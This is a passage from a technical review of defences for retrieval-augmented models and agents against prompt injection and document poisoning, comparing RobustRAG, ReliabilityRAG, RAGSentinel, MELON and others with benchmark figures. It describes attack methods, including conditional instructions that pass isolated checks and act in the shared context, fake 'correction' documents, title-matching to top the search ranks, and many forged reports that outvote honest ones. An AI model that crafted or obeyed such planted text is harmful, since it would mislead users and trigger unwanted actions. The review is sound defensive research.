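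Shen and colleagues found that using keywords reduced GPT-4o-mini's biography score from 81 to 61. Their own system, ReliabilityRAG, scored 80. It uses the isolated answers only to choose which documents the model reads together, so most of the loss seems to come from writing the biography from keywords instead of the documents.

### Running time

Ten passages mean ten runs, but RobustRAG did not take ten times as long. On one A100 graphics processor, Mistral took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary RAG:

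| Task | Ordinary RAG | Keywords | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers, one worked example in the prompt | 0.44 s | 1.22 s | 0.51 s |
| Short answers, four worked examples | 0.46 s | 1.68 s | 1.32 s |
| Biographies | 7.69 s | 14.90 s | 9.62 s |

The multiple-choice vote took 0.62 seconds instead of 0.38. The slowdown is modest because each of the ten runs reads only one passage, so together they read each passage once, as a single run does. But every run also has to read the rest of the prompt, including the worked examples. Going from one worked example to four therefore made the probability method more than twice as slow, while it barely slowed ordinary RAG.

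Repeating the instructions in every run matters for agents, whose standing instructions and tool descriptions can be long. If 20 supplier reports have 500 tokens each and the instructions have 200, a single run reads 10,200 tokens and 20 isolated runs read 14,000, which is 37% more. With 2,000 tokens of instructions, the totals are 12,000 and 50,000, more than four times as many. Software that processes the shared instructions once and reuses the result would avoid most of the extra processing, and Xiang and colleagues suggest it as an improvement. It would not reduce the text that the runs generate, so a model that reasons at length before answering would still do so in each of the 20 runs.

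Other teams measured longer delays. In Quan and colleagues' tests, RobustRAG took 2.4 to 3.6 seconds per question, five to seven times as long as ordinary RAG. Tan and colleagues measured about 26 seconds, more than four times as long as their own method took. Differences in hardware, prompts and the number of parallel runs could explain much of the variation.

The probability method can be impractical on a hosted model. Xiang and colleagues did not run it on GPT-3.5 because each call returned the probabilities for only one next token. Generating a 100-token biography from ten passages would take about 1,000 calls, each reprocessing its whole prompt.

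### Questions that need several documents

Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG only on questions that one good passage can answer. Suppose instead that an agent must find out who directs the company that supplied some pumps. One report says Harlow Ltd supplied them, and another says Maria Keller directs Harlow Ltd. The instance that gets the first report can't name the director, and the instance that gets the second has nothing linking Keller to the pumps. The other 18 instances have neither fact, so all 20 should reply "I don't know". A single run with both reports could answer easily.

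The keyword method can't join the two facts and also keep out a name that only one poisoned report mentions. Its last step receives words from every instance. If the two instances reported what they knew instead of abstaining, the threshold would be only 0.4 mentions, and both "Harlow Ltd" and "Maria Keller" would reach the final list, but a poisoned report could add any other name too. Keeping that name out takes a threshold above one, which also removes "Maria Keller", because only one honest report mentions her.

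Research on long documents has met the same difficulty even with no attacker. *SPD-RAG* (2026) describes two problems with having separate runs read parts of a text: one part may depend on another, or two parts may contradict each other. A vote can settle contradictions but cannot give a run the information it needs from another part. In LongAgent, one of the systems the paper describes, a leader lets the separate readers exchange messages. This can connect dependent parts, but the readers are no longer isolated, so a poisoned part could influence the others.

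Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, split the loss into three factors. The share of the ideal score that a divided system keeps is

(share kept by a perfect division) × (share kept by the combining step) × (share kept by the individual readers)

The first factor assumes perfect readers and a perfect combining step, so it reflects only the loss caused by dividing the text. When it is low, better models do not help, a problem called the "Silo Effect". In the pump example, where instances can only name a director or abstain, the factor is zero. Division helps when the parts depend little on each other and the whole text is so long that a single run processes it unreliably. On some very long inputs, weaker models reading in parts did better than GPT-4o reading everything at once.

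Giving each reader a better question can sometimes avoid the loss. To find the second-smallest number in a long text, Xu and colleagues' planner has every reader return the two smallest numbers in its part, and a manager model then picks the second-smallest overall. This works well when no part is poisoned, but the combining step no longer limits any one reader's influence. A poisoned part could make its reader report two false numbers lower than all the real ones, and the larger of them would become the answer.

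Measurements of the loss of accuracy on real questions disagree. Quan and colleagues tested RobustRAG on HotpotQA, a set of questions written to need two Wikipedia articles. Without an attack, RobustRAG reduced accuracy from 73% to 57% with Mistral-7B, from 76% to 55% with Llama-3.1-8B, and from 71% to 55% with Qwen-2.5-7B. These losses of 16 to 21 points are much larger than the same models' losses on Natural Questions. However, Llama with RobustRAG did better on HotpotQA when one passage was poisoned (64% to 68%) than when none was (55%), which is hard to explain except as noise or a difference in set-up.

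Tan and colleagues found no extra loss of accuracy on HotpotQA. With RobustRAG, Mistral-7B rose from 55% to 57%, while Vicuna-7B fell from 55% to 44%, a smaller drop than on Natural Questions. Some HotpotQA questions may be answerable from one article or from memory, in which case the set would understate the loss on questions that require combining articles.

MuSiQue should be a stricter test because its questions chain several simpler ones together. Lee and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B 100 of these questions with 20 paragraphs each, some relevant and some not:

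| How the model read the paragraphs | Exactly right |
|---|---|
| All 20 in one context | 14% |
| Five chosen at random, read separately, then a vote | 12% |
| The five with the best relevance scores, read separately, then a weighted vote | 24% |
| The five with the best relevance scores, read together | 30% |

The fairest comparison is between the last two rows, where scoring agents had already picked out promising paragraphs. Reading those paragraphs separately instead of together lowered accuracy from 30% to 24%, although with only 100 questions the difference could be due to chance. The gap was largest when the five chosen paragraphs left out part of the chain. Isolation alone doesn't easily explain this, because reading five paragraphs together cannot supply a missing one. Separate reading still got 24% right, so paragraphs that hold the last link of a chain must often be enough for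 a correct guess. None of these figures are certified, and the relevance scores would give an attacker another target.

Xiang and colleagues propose breaking a complex question into simple ones and running RobustRAG on each, but leave this to future work. The agent would first ask who supplied the pumps, and then who directs the supplier, Harlow Ltd. The guarantee would carry over from step to step, but each fact would need its own majority. To withstand one injected report, at least two reports that the attacker cannot push out must name the supplier, and at least two such reports must name the director. Certified accuracy would also fall with each step. If each step were certified 38% of the time and the steps were independent, both would be certified only 14% of the time.

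### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published certified accuracy for a model released in 2025 or 2026. Tan et al. tested Qwen3-8B and GPT-5-mini, but their certificate covers the embedding, not the answer. With GPT-5-mini on Natural Questions, the average limit was 0.93 radians (about 53 degrees). They also report 55% accuracy, but only under one particular attack. Shen et al. and Quan et al. also prove theorems about their systems, but they report accuracy only under attacks they tried, on models from 2024 or earlier.

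Nobody has repeated the keyword tests, possibly because the procedure may have to check up to 32,768 final answers for one question. The amount of computation does not explain the lack of multiple-choice results, since those tests take about ten short runs per question, or 1,000 for a set of 100. The proof also requires a model that always gives the same answer to the same text, which hosted models often do not guarantee.

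A current model would probably certify more questions, because it would misread fewer passages. The old results only weakly support this, since GPT-3.5 certified about as many news questions as the two 7B models and did better than them only on Natural Questions. Even a better model could not certify an answer that only one passage contains, because no vote can guarantee that answer against one injected passage.

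## Attack experiments on question answering

A certificate covers every attack within its limit, but Xiang and colleagues could certify only about a third of the questions with short answers. The rest have to be tested with actual attacks. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the system gives the output the attacker chose. A high rate proves that a system is weak, but a system with a low rate may still fail against attacks that weren't tested.

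### RobustRAG's own tests

Xiang and colleagues placed one malicious passage among the ten for each question. In the injection tests, the passage instructed the model to give a particular wrong answer. In the poisoning tests, it was a false text by GPT-4 that supported the wrong answer. Each passage repeated its message ten times to make the attack stronger. The attacks succeeded at these rates:

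| Questions | Model | Attack | Ordinary RAG | Keywords | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | Mistral-7B | Injection | 66% | 15% | 5% |
| | | False text | 80% | 15% | 11% |
| | Llama-2-7B | Injection | 97% | 12% | 5% |
| | | False text | 76% | 11% | 3% |
| Natural Questions | Mistral-7B | Injection | 85% | 11% | 7% |
| | | False text | 37% | 12% | 7% |
| | Llama-2-7B | Injection | 93% | 10% | 6% |
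| | | False text | 38% | 9% | 5% |

With GPT-3.5, the attacks worked 14% to 82% of the time on ordinary RAG and about 5% of the time on the keyword method. For biographies, the attacker tried to get the text to include a false date of birth or the claim that the person "is a good guy". This worked 44% to 100% of the time on ordinary RAG and never on RobustRAG.

These successes are consistent with the certificates, which cover one malicious passage out of ten. With Mistral and keywords, 38% of the news questions had a certificate, so an attack could in principle succeed on the other 62%. Some of the successes may also be accidental, because an attack counted as successful if the model's response contained the attacker's answer anywhere, and a model sometimes gives the same wrong answer without an attack.

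### How a single answer passes the keyword filter

The keyword threshold probably explains some of the successful attacks. For short answers, at least 20% of the instances that do not abstain must mention a keyword for it to be kept. If only five instances answer, including the malicious one, any keyword the malicious instance writes meets the threshold.

Suppose the question is which mountain is the highest. Four honest instances answer "Everest", the malicious one answers "Fuji", and the other five abstain. Everest would win a plain vote 4 to 1. The keyword method gives the model both names without the counts, so the model has to choose based on its training. That is probably enough to pick the highest mountain, but it may not be enough to pick the winner of an election held last week.

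Questions that only a few instances answer are probably common. Shen and colleagues found the correct answer word for word in 26% of the documents their Google searches returned for the 100 news questions that Xiang and colleagues used, 31% for Natural Questions, and 19% for a set of trivia questions. At those rates, two or three passages in ten contain the answer, and the attacker's passage brings the number of answers to three or four. The real number of answers may be higher, because some passages word the answer differently and some instances answer when they should abstain.

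The results in the table fit this explanation. In every row, attacks succeeded less often against the probability method, which has no such threshold. For biographies, the threshold was 40% of the answering instances, so a lone answer could pass only if one or two instances answered. Other differences between the methods could also have contributed, and Xiang and colleagues do not break down the successes by the number of instances that answered.

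The published certification procedure does not explicitly check for a threshold this low. Unless the code does, the keyword method's certified accuracy on short answers may be too high.

A simple fix would be to require at least b + 1 mentions, however few instances answer. With b = 1, "Everest" would stay on the list and "Fuji" would not. But when only one passage contains the right answer, the filter would remove that answer even with no attack. This would not weaken the defense, because a vote cannot protect those questions against a malicious passage anyway.

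The same arithmetic limits the keyword method's defense against two malicious passages. With ten instances, the threshold never exceeds two, so two malicious instances can always add any word to the list.

### Two outside tests with higher rates

Kim, Lee and Koo (2025), in *Rescuing the Unpoisoned*, measured attack success rates of 73% to 80% against RobustRAG on MS MARCO. The attacks disguised false passages by swapping synonyms, paraphrasing, or both. Kim and colleagues designed these disguises to evade their own filter, RAGDefender, rather than RobustRAG.

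The number of poisoned passages matters more than how they were disguised. There were two poisoned passages for every clean one, and only one of the clean passages contained the answer. That is far more poison than any vote is guaranteed to withstand, whatever threshold the keyword method uses. Even the mildest setting in the main tests had as many poisoned passages as clean ones, and the attack on RobustRAG with GPT-4o succeeded 78% of the time in that setting. These results confirm that voting fails when most passages are poisoned, but they don't show a flaw in the proof.

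RAGDefender kept the rate between 8% and 13% in the same disguised attacks, even when most passages were false, because it treats agreement between passages as a sign of poisoning. It sorts the passages into two clusters and picks out the five most important words. If more than half of the passages contain most of those words, it labels the larger cluster as poisoned, and otherwise the smaller one. It then removes as many passages as that cluster contains, starting with those that most resemble one another.

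This works when an attacker mass-produces similar texts and the honest passages have little in common. It could fail badly when honest sources agree. If 15 honest supplier reports describe the same fraud in similar words, the rule could discard all 15 and keep the other five. The rule also always removes at least one passage, because clustering produces two groups even when nothing is poisoned. Results with a poisoned majority are therefore weak evidence of how RAGDefender would perform against one bad document among many good ones. With six poisoned passages for every clean one, RAGDefender reduced average attack success from 64% to 13% in one RAG design, but only from 90% to 62% in another.

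The other outside test used only one poisoned document. In *Logic Hijacking of RAG*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote documents that first acknowledge the correct answer and then report a correction to it. For example, the correct number of episodes in season 4 of *Chicago Fire* is 23. The planted document gives 23 as the previously accepted count, then cites a dated production record as confirmation of 24. The documents averaged 40 words and contained no commands.

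Zhao and colleagues tested this attack, called Monologue, and four older ones on 100 questions from each of three sets. The system retrieved five passages per question and used Llama-3.1-8B. They then ran the same documents against a defence in the style of RobustRAG. Each cell gives the attack success rate without and with isolation:

| Attack | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
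| Monologue | 82% → 43% | 82% → 39% | 40% → 20% |
| CorruptRAG-AK, which calls the right answer outdated | 65% → 48% | 49% → 34% | 60% → 29% |
| AuthChain, which cites invented authorities | 58% → 41% | 63% → 32% | 33% → 21% |
| Prompt injection | 49% → 33% | 56% → 35% | 48% → 12% |
| PoisonedRAG, a plain false text | 34% → 25% | 33% → 27% | 14% → 18% |

Isolation helped in all but one cell, but the remaining rates are much higher than in RobustRAG's own tests. One poisoned document is within the number that RobustRAG allows, but five passages can produce at most five answers. If the defence used RobustRAG's settings for short answers, the filter's threshold of 20% was therefore at most one answer, so every word passed on every question and no certificate was possible. A plain vote among the five instances could still have protected questions where the right answer led by at least two votes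 among the four clean passages that stayed on the list.

Isolation also seems to make much of Monologue's strategy ineffective. When all the documents share a context, a story about a corrected record explains why the others still give the old answer. Instances that read the other documents separately never see that story. On Natural Questions, attack success rates ranged from 34% to 82% without isolation and from 25% to 48% with it, and an older attack had the highest rate under isolation. The remaining attack success probably depends more on how few passages contain the answer and how the system combines them than on how persuasive the false document is.

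AstuteRAG, a defence that compares the documents with the model's own memory but does not isolate them, did about as well against Monologue. It kept the attack's success rate to 30%, 46% and 21% on the three sets. The test favoured AstuteRAG because the questions were about older facts that a model may remember. It would be less useful for questions about a supplier's latest invoice.

### ReliabilityRAG and the largest consistent group

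ReliabilityRAG gives the model the largest set of documents for which the answers it produces from each document alone do not contradict each other. This set is a maximum independent set in a graph where each document is a point and a line joins any two documents whose answers conflict. With 20 documents there are about a million possible sets, which an ordinary processor can check in milliseconds.

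Several consistent sets may tie for largest. In a five-document example by Shen and colleagues, documents 1, 2 and 3 are consistent, and so are documents 1, 2 and 5. The system chooses the first set because document 3 ranks higher in the search results than document 5. Rank only breaks ties, so the system always chooses a larger set of low-ranked documents over a smaller set of high-ranked ones.

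The theorem assumes that the attacker controls at most a fifth of the documents. It also assumes limits on how often the checker reports false contradictions between honest answers and how often it misses real contradictions between an honest answer and a malicious one. With 16 honest documents out of 20 and false contradictions at their maximum rate of about 3%, the checker can miss at most about 16% of real contradictions. If false contradictions are half as common, it can miss up to about 25%.

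The proof relies on how hard it is for a malicious document to join a large honest group. If the honest documents include a consistent group of 12, a malicious one can displace it only by appearing consistent with at least 11 honest documents. If the checker misses 20% of contradictions and its mistakes are independent, the chance that any of four malicious documents does this is about 0.04%, even counting every possible choice of 11 documents.

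But the mistakes are probably not independent, because honest answers are mostly alike. If the checker misjudges a wording once, it will probably misjudge it every time. The chance would then be closer to 20% than to 0.04%.

The theorem also requires "large enough" numbers of documents, and 20 is not large enough. For 16 honest documents, with false contradictions at their maximum rate, the proof's upper bound on the chance that they break up the honest group is at least 29%. Shen and colleagues therefore simulated small cases, with a 5% rate of false contradictions and a 20% or 40% rate of missed ones. Malicious documents almost never entered the largest set until there were more than about three among 10 documents or seven among 20. The simulated mistakes were again independent.

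### How ReliabilityRAG did under attack

Shen and colleagues poisoned one passage in ten with a prompt injection and measured how many answers GPT-4o-mini got right. For biographies, another model scored the responses out of 100.

| Task | System | No attack | First passage poisoned | Last passage poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | Ordinary RAG | 77 | 49 | 64 |
| | RobustRAG, keywords | 71 | 68 | 70 |
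| | ReliabilityRAG | 76 | 70 | 76 |
| Natural Questions | Ordinary RAG | 67 | 31 | 41 |
| | RobustRAG, keywords | 60 | 58 | 59 |
| | ReliabilityRAG | 66 | 60 | 65 |
| Biographies | Ordinary RAG | 81 | 66 | 10 |
| | RobustRAG, keywords | 61 | 60 | 61 |
| | ReliabilityRAG | 80 | 78 | 79 |

ReliabilityRAG lost more accuracy than RobustRAG when the first passage was malicious, but it started with higher accuracy and remained more accurate. The difference was largest for biographies, where the model benefits from reading whole documents.

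ReliabilityRAG also did better than RobustRAG when more passages were poisoned. Shen and colleagues prepared a cleaner set of news questions in which every document contained the answer, then poisoned the four lowest-ranked of ten documents, twice the share that ReliabilityRAG's main theorem allows. With Mistral-7B, ReliabilityRAG still answered about 52% of the questions correctly, and RobustRAG about 26%.

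Some of this protection may have little to do with detecting contradictions. In another test with Mistral, Shen and colleagues reversed the checker's result half the time, making it no better than a coin toss. The system still got 51% to 55% of news questions right with one poisoned passage, compared with 12% to 49% for ordinary RAG. Even with a random graph, the system keeps only some of the documents, so it often drops the poisoned one by chance.

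### Trusting the top results more

Checking every possible set becomes impractical with many more than 20 documents, so for larger collections Shen and colleagues draw small random samples, get an answer from each, and look for the largest consistent group of samples. Higher-ranked documents are more likely to be sampled. In the main tests, the system drew 20 samples of two documents each from 50, and each document had 90% of the weight of the one above it.

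The top document therefore gets about 10% of the draws and the last one about 0.06%. If the top document is poisoned, a sample of two has a 0.9², or 81%, chance of being clean. Shen and colleagues calculate that the chance that most of the 20 samples are clean is then at least 97.9%. They conclude that the final answer is robust at least that often, but this assumes that the system always chooses correctly when most samples are clean.

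Their own measurements are much less favourable. With Mistral on news questions, a poisoned top document reached the final selection 61% of the time. The system drops the many clean samples that contain nothing useful, so poisoned samples make up a larger share of the rest. A sample with one clean and one poisoned document may also produce the clean document's answer. The system then detects no contradiction and passes the poisoned document to the final step.

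The weights protect strongly against poisoned documents at the bottom of the list. A document in last place reached the final selection only 0.8% of the time, and the attack success rate fell from about 22% when the poisoned document was at the top to 1% when it was at the bottom. With the poisoned document at the top, the attack succeeded more often than it did against RobustRAG.

The guarantee has the same imbalance. It requires more than half of the samples to be clean on average. This condition still holds if the 38 lowest-ranked documents are poisoned, but it fails if the top four are. The guarantee is therefore valuable only if attackers find it hard to reach the top ranks. Shen and colleagues argue that this is hard because search engines have fought manipulation for over two decades, but they did not measure the difficulty. Xiang and colleagues instead assume that an attacker can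 fake any rank.

Getting a planted document into the search results can be easy when the search lacks a web search engine's defences. Zhao and colleagues gave each planted document the user's question as its title, and the search returned it among the top five for 97% to 100% of the questions, usually in first place. The search covered a fixed collection of documents and ranked them by similarity to the question, with no measure of reputation. Many companies search their internal documents in a similar way.

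### Attacks aimed at the contradiction check

Shen and colleagues also tried to fool their own system with a planted document that told the model to answer "A or B", where A is the correct answer and B is the one the attacker wants. They chose this answer because the checker rarely finds a contradiction between "A" and "A or B", and they scored it as wrong.

When this document ranked first, it reached the final selection 72% of the time, up from 61% for an ordinary injection. But accuracy also rose, from 55% to 58%. The model read the planted document alongside benign ones that gave the answer "A", and it usually chose A. The attacker had to weaken the message to get it past the check.

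A document could avoid this compromise with an instruction such as "if this is the only document, output A; otherwise, output B", which Shen and colleagues mention. The isolated instance would output A, the honest answer, and the checker would find no contradiction. The document would then enter the shared context of the final step, where the same instruction calls for B. Their proof does not cover this attack. They consider it impractical because a successful attack must eventually produce an answer that conflicts with the honest documents. However, that conflict would appear only after the check is over.

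This weakness arises because ReliabilityRAG lets the model read the selected documents together. RobustRAG's final step contains only keywords or combined probabilities, so a document that is harmless when read alone cannot do harm later. ReliabilityRAG produces better biographies, but with a risk that the published tests do not measure.

### Geometric versions of agreement

PRA-RAG and RAGSentinel also look for agreement, but they compare numerical representations instead of answers. In PRA-RAG, Tan and colleagues take every subset of a fixed size from the documents and represent each subset as a point in space. They then find the smallest ball that is centred on one of these points and contains more than half of them. They average the documents in the subset at the ball's centre, giving more weight to those closest to the question, and give the result to the model.

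The subsets have to be small for most of them to be clean. With ten documents and two poisoned ones, 28 of the 45 possible pairs are clean, but only 56 of the 120 possible groups of three are, so PRA-RAG could use at most two documents at a time.

Tan and colleagues prove that an attacker can move the centre by at most twice the radius of a ball that still holds a majority after the attack. Finding the best ball is slow, so in practice they use an approximation, which raises the limit to three times the radius. They measure distance as an angle, which cannot exceed 180 degrees, so this limit is uninformative once the radius reaches 60 degrees. The limit on movement requires only that most subsets be clean. To conclude that the chosen subset is clean, they also assume that clean and poisoned texts lie apart in the space.

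PRA-RAG's best result was on MS MARCO with 20% of the passages poisoned, where Tan and colleagues report that it reduced attack success to 1% with 71% accuracy. They designed PRA-RAG mainly to defend against false information, not prompt injection, so it is hard to recommend for an agent that reads strangers' emails, which could contain either.

RAGSentinel compares how the documents change the internal state of a separate open model. Quan and colleagues keep the dimensions that respond most, shorten unusually large changes, and subtract the average change, which mostly reflects the shared topic. They find the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the documents. Unlike an average, it stays close to the majority even if a few points are extreme. The system scores each document by its distance from the median and from its nearest neighbours, and keeps at most half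 of them.

The proof requires an honest majority, a minimum distance between poisoned and honest documents, and honest documents that change the internal state in similar ways. Quan and colleagues defend the minimum distance by arguing that a false claim leaves a trace that rewording cannot remove. Their experiments support this for the texts they tested, but the theorem still assumes the minimum distance.

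They report consistently low attack success on three question sets, with three families of models and three kinds of poisoning. The system also withstood three attacks whose designers knew the whole procedure but could not query the separate model. That restriction may not hold in practice, because the separate model can be any open model, and an attacker could download likely candidates and test attacks on them. Zhao and colleagues did something similar against ordinary RAG. They used other models to revise their documents before attacking Llama, which raised success on Natural Questions from 72% to 82%.

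Like ReliabilityRAG, RAGSentinel is vulnerable to conditional instructions. It examines each document alone and then puts the selected ones into a single context, so a document could pass the examination with an instruction that takes effect only afterwards.

### One attacker with many documents

All the guarantees above assume a limit on the number of poisoned documents, so their value depends on how hard it is for an attacker to add another. Xiang et al., Shen et al. and Tan et al. all expect the number to stay small because it is hard to get many malicious pages into the results, but none of them measured how hard it is.

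Writing the text costs an attacker almost nothing. Zhao and colleagues wrote documents of about 40 words with a 9-billion-parameter model running on their own machines. The attacker also has to publish each document where the agent will look and get it to rank well. This is much easier on a forum with free accounts than on a few trusted sites.

The attacker may not need many pages either. At the rate Shen and colleagues found for news questions, two or three of ten results contain the right answer. If the other honest pages contain nothing useful, three planted pages that give the same wrong answer would often match or outnumber the pages with the right one.

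Agreement then helps the attacker, who can make all the planted pages agree exactly, while honest sources use different dates, round numbers differently, or are out of date. Suppose five honest supplier reports describe a payment as fraudulent, six forged ones describe it as legitimate, and nine contain nothing relevant. ReliabilityRAG would drop the nine, keep the six forged reports as the largest consistent group, and remove the five honest ones before the model reads anything. An ordinary system would have shown the model both sets of reports, and a capable model might have noticed the conflict and asked for help.

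RAGDefender does the opposite and treats similar documents as suspicious. That might catch the six forged reports if they share enough wording. But honest news sites often reprint the same agency story, and their copies would look just as suspicious. It is often impossible to tell from the text alone whether ten similar pages come from ten witnesses, one news agency or one attacker.

Other defences try to keep planted documents out of the search results. RAGPart, by Pathmanathan and colleagues, splits documents into parts during the search so that text written to match a particular question has less effect on the ranking. This could reduce b, but the vote still has to handle any planted documents that get through.

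Zhao and colleagues recommend requiring several sources to confirm a change before an agent accepts it, and using digital signatures to verify where documents come from. Requiring several sources does not help if one attacker wrote them all, so the operator first needs signatures or ownership records. The operator could then group documents by owner before the vote, and an attacker who wanted 20 votes would need 20 owners that look unrelated. That may still be easy on platforms with free accounts, but treating a whole platform as one owner would give thousands of honest users a single vote between them.

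## Tests on agents that take actions

Grouping documents by owner limits how many votes one attacker gets on a single question. But an agent may search, open a file, send a message and then make a payment, and each step changes what the agent reads next. A defence has to limit a document's influence over the whole sequence, which is harder than limiting its influence on one answer.

### What changes when the output is an action

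Voting requires a rule for deciding when two outputs are the same. This is easy for multiple-choice answers but harder for actions. Two instances might propose the same payment with different notes attached, which the program should treat as a match, or payments to account numbers that differ by one digit, which it should not. Honest votes split between calls that would do the same thing if the rule is too strict, and honest votes can count toward an attacker's call if it is too loose.

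Later steps also depend on earlier ones. Suppose 20 instances are searching for information on a supplier, and each chooses a page to open. Instances that open different pages then have different information, and may no longer be deciding the same question. If the program instead opens the page chosen most often and shows it to all 20, a single poisoned page can influence every instance. To keep the instances isolated, the program has to divide every new result among them, just as it divided the original documents.

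Actions have side effects too, so the instances should only propose them, and the program should carry out the winning action. This applies even to opening a web page, because the address can carry information to whoever runs the site, as in EchoLeak.

A poisoned result can also influence later runs if an agent saves it in a note, because any run that reads the note is no longer isolated. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, describe earlier attacks that planted text in an agent's long-term memory and kept steering its later decisions. Most tests do not cover this. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of how agents fail, warns that success in controlled injection tests does not show that an agent can withstand hostile content it repeatedly retrieves and transforms.

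### Voting on steps or on whole runs

An operator can hold a vote after every step, or let each instance finish the task in a sandbox and then hold one vote on the full sequences of actions. The second method keeps runs isolated until the end, but long sequences rarely match. If each step is right 90% of the time, all the steps are right in only 12% of 20-step runs and in about one in 38,000 100-step runs. Many tasks also have several correct sequences, so even two correct runs may not match.

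Voting on whole runs is therefore practical mainly when the program compares only the last action, such as whether to pay. The margin rule then applies as before, as long as no two instances read the same poisoned page. This is hard to ensure if every instance can search freely, because a high-ranking page may appear in most runs and control most of the votes. The program could avoid this by assigning each website to one instance.

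Voting on every step makes matching easier, but a limit that is strict for one step can be weak over a long task. If an attacker has at most a 1% chance of changing any given step, the chance of changing at least one of 100 steps could be 63% if the steps are independent, and higher if they are not. Keeping the total below 1% would require a limit of about 0.01% per step. With a plain vote, the guarantee covers the whole task if every margin is above 2b, but a single close vote ends it. If 95% of votes have a margin above 2b and the steps are independent, only 36% of 20-step tasks are guaranteed from start to finish.

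Guarantees that hold separately can also fail when combined within one decision. *CAGE* (Delattre, Wang and Cao, 2026) shows this for permission checks on the data that tools return. The paper does not study injection, but the arithmetic is general. Suppose an agent may approve a transaction if its risk score is at most 0.60 on a credit check or 0.52 on a sanctions check, and the agent receives a score of 0.46 labelled as a credit check. If only the score is wrong, and it is too low by up to 0.10, the true value is at most 0.56, which is acceptable for a credit check. If only the label is wrong, 0.46 is acceptable for a sanctions check. But if both are wrong, the sanctions score could be as high as 0.56, which is over the 0.52 limit, so the agent should not approve the transaction. A program that checks for one error at a time would miss this.

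### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested voting on each step with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

Each move was a separate task for the model. The prompt contained the overall strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model replied with the next move and the resulting position. Two replies counted as the same vote only if both the move and the position matched exactly. The program kept sampling replies until one answer led every other by d votes.

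Suppose each vote is right with probability p, where p is above one half, and all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. The chance that the wrong answer wins a step is then

1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))^d)

and the chance of at least one error in s steps is

1 − (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^d)^(−s)

Each one-vote increase in the lead multiplies the odds of a correct answer by p/(1 − p). At 90% accuracy this factor is 9, so a lead of nine votes gives odds of about 387 million to one. Over a million steps, the chance of failure is then about 0.26%, compared with 2.3% for a lead of eight and 19% for a lead of seven. Reaching a lead of nine takes about 11 votes per step on average, or more than 11 million model calls for the whole task.

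Voting on longer stretches of moves quickly requires too many attempts. If each vote covered 100 moves at 90% accuracy per move, the program would need about 34,000 attempts to get one useful vote, according to Meyerson and colleagues' formula.

The model in the experiment, GPT-4.1-mini, made roughly one error in a thousand moves, so a lead of three votes was enough for the program to solve the whole puzzle without a mistake. The program also discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, because these were more often wrong.

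The formula assumes that errors are independent. To support this assumption, Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on the same 10,000 sampled steps and found no step that went wrong both times. But at that error rate each run would contain only about ten errors, so the test can rule out only a strong correlation. In the full run, the first two votes on a step were both wrong more often than independence predicts, unless the program discarded the suspicious answers. One step took 18 rounds of voting. A single bad step is enough to ruin a run. If the model gives the wrong answer 60% of the time on some step, and an answer needs a lead of nine votes to win, the wrong answer will win more than 97% of the time.

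The experiment had no attacker. All the votes on a step came from the same prompt, so they could correct the model's random errors but could not limit the influence of anyone who could write to that prompt. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) treats the million-step result as an example of its theory, in which small steps and cross-checks keep errors from building up. It adds that the match is only structural, because the theory covers deterministic checks, not repeated random votes.

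No published experiment seems to have tested voting on tool calls while someone attacks the agent. The case for this kind of voting rests on the margin rule and on results from question answering.

### One instance per document, with a restricted answer

Some tasks need no vote, because each document calls for its own decision. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe a design for such tasks called map-reduce, named after a method for dividing large computations among many machines:

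1. The program starts an isolated instance for each document. The instance cannot take harmful actions, such as calling arbitrary tools.
2. The instance returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no, a number, or a category from a fixed list. The program rejects anything else.
3. Ordinary code combines the answers, or another model with access to tools acts on them.

Suppose a user asks an agent to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounting department. A separate model instance reads each file and returns only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can get a malicious file sent to accounting, but could have done the same with a fake invoice. The malicious file cannot make the agent send any other file. This holds only if the model that sends the email attaches the files without reading them. If it reads them to write a summary, any injected instructions enter a context that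 has tools.

The same design can rank job applications. An applicant can raise their own score by hiding text in their CV, but that text cannot make the model reject everyone who worked for a certain company, because the instances that read the other CVs never receive it.

The restriction controls the form of an answer but not whether it is true or reasonable. Suppose 20 instances each return a delivery time in days, 19 of them return 10, and the one with the poisoned report returns a million. All 20 answers are valid numbers, but their average is about 50,000 days, while their median is still 10. When several documents feed into a joint decision, the rule for combining the answers therefore matters as much as the restricted format. To address this, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest code that resists tampering with individual inputs, and they cite RobustRAG as a similar approach.

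Map-reduce cannot handle tasks whose important facts the designer cannot list in advance. An instance that can return only "invoice" or "not an invoice" cannot report that the supplier has changed its bank details. The design also cannot handle questions that need several documents, or instructions such as "follow the set-up steps in this file". For written comparisons of job candidates, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest having a model that has not read the CVs write a template with blanks, which code then fills in. This keeps injections away from the model with tools, but a CV can still supply a false number of years of experience.

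They accept these limits because they doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with the current kind of language model. They assess the proposed designs in their ten case studies by argument, without measuring attack success or task completion, so the case studies are not evidence of how the pattern performs in a deployed agent.

### MELON: running the agent without the user's request

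The distance-to-instability test counts votes. Other defences let one agent read everything, then run it again with the input changed in one particular way to see whether it still proposes the same action.

*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the user's request with a neutral one in a second run. If a user asks for a summary of some emails and the agent proposes a bank transfer, the program gives the emails to the second run with a request such as to summarise the content and carry out any instructions in it. If the second run also proposes the transfer, the proposal probably came from the emails, and the program stops the agent.

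The two runs may reach the malicious action at different times, because the original run might do some of the user's work first. MELON therefore stores every tool call from the second run and compares each new call from the original run with all of them. It converts the calls into short descriptions and measures how similar their embeddings are. For emails, it compares only the recipients, because the wording of an injected message may vary between runs.

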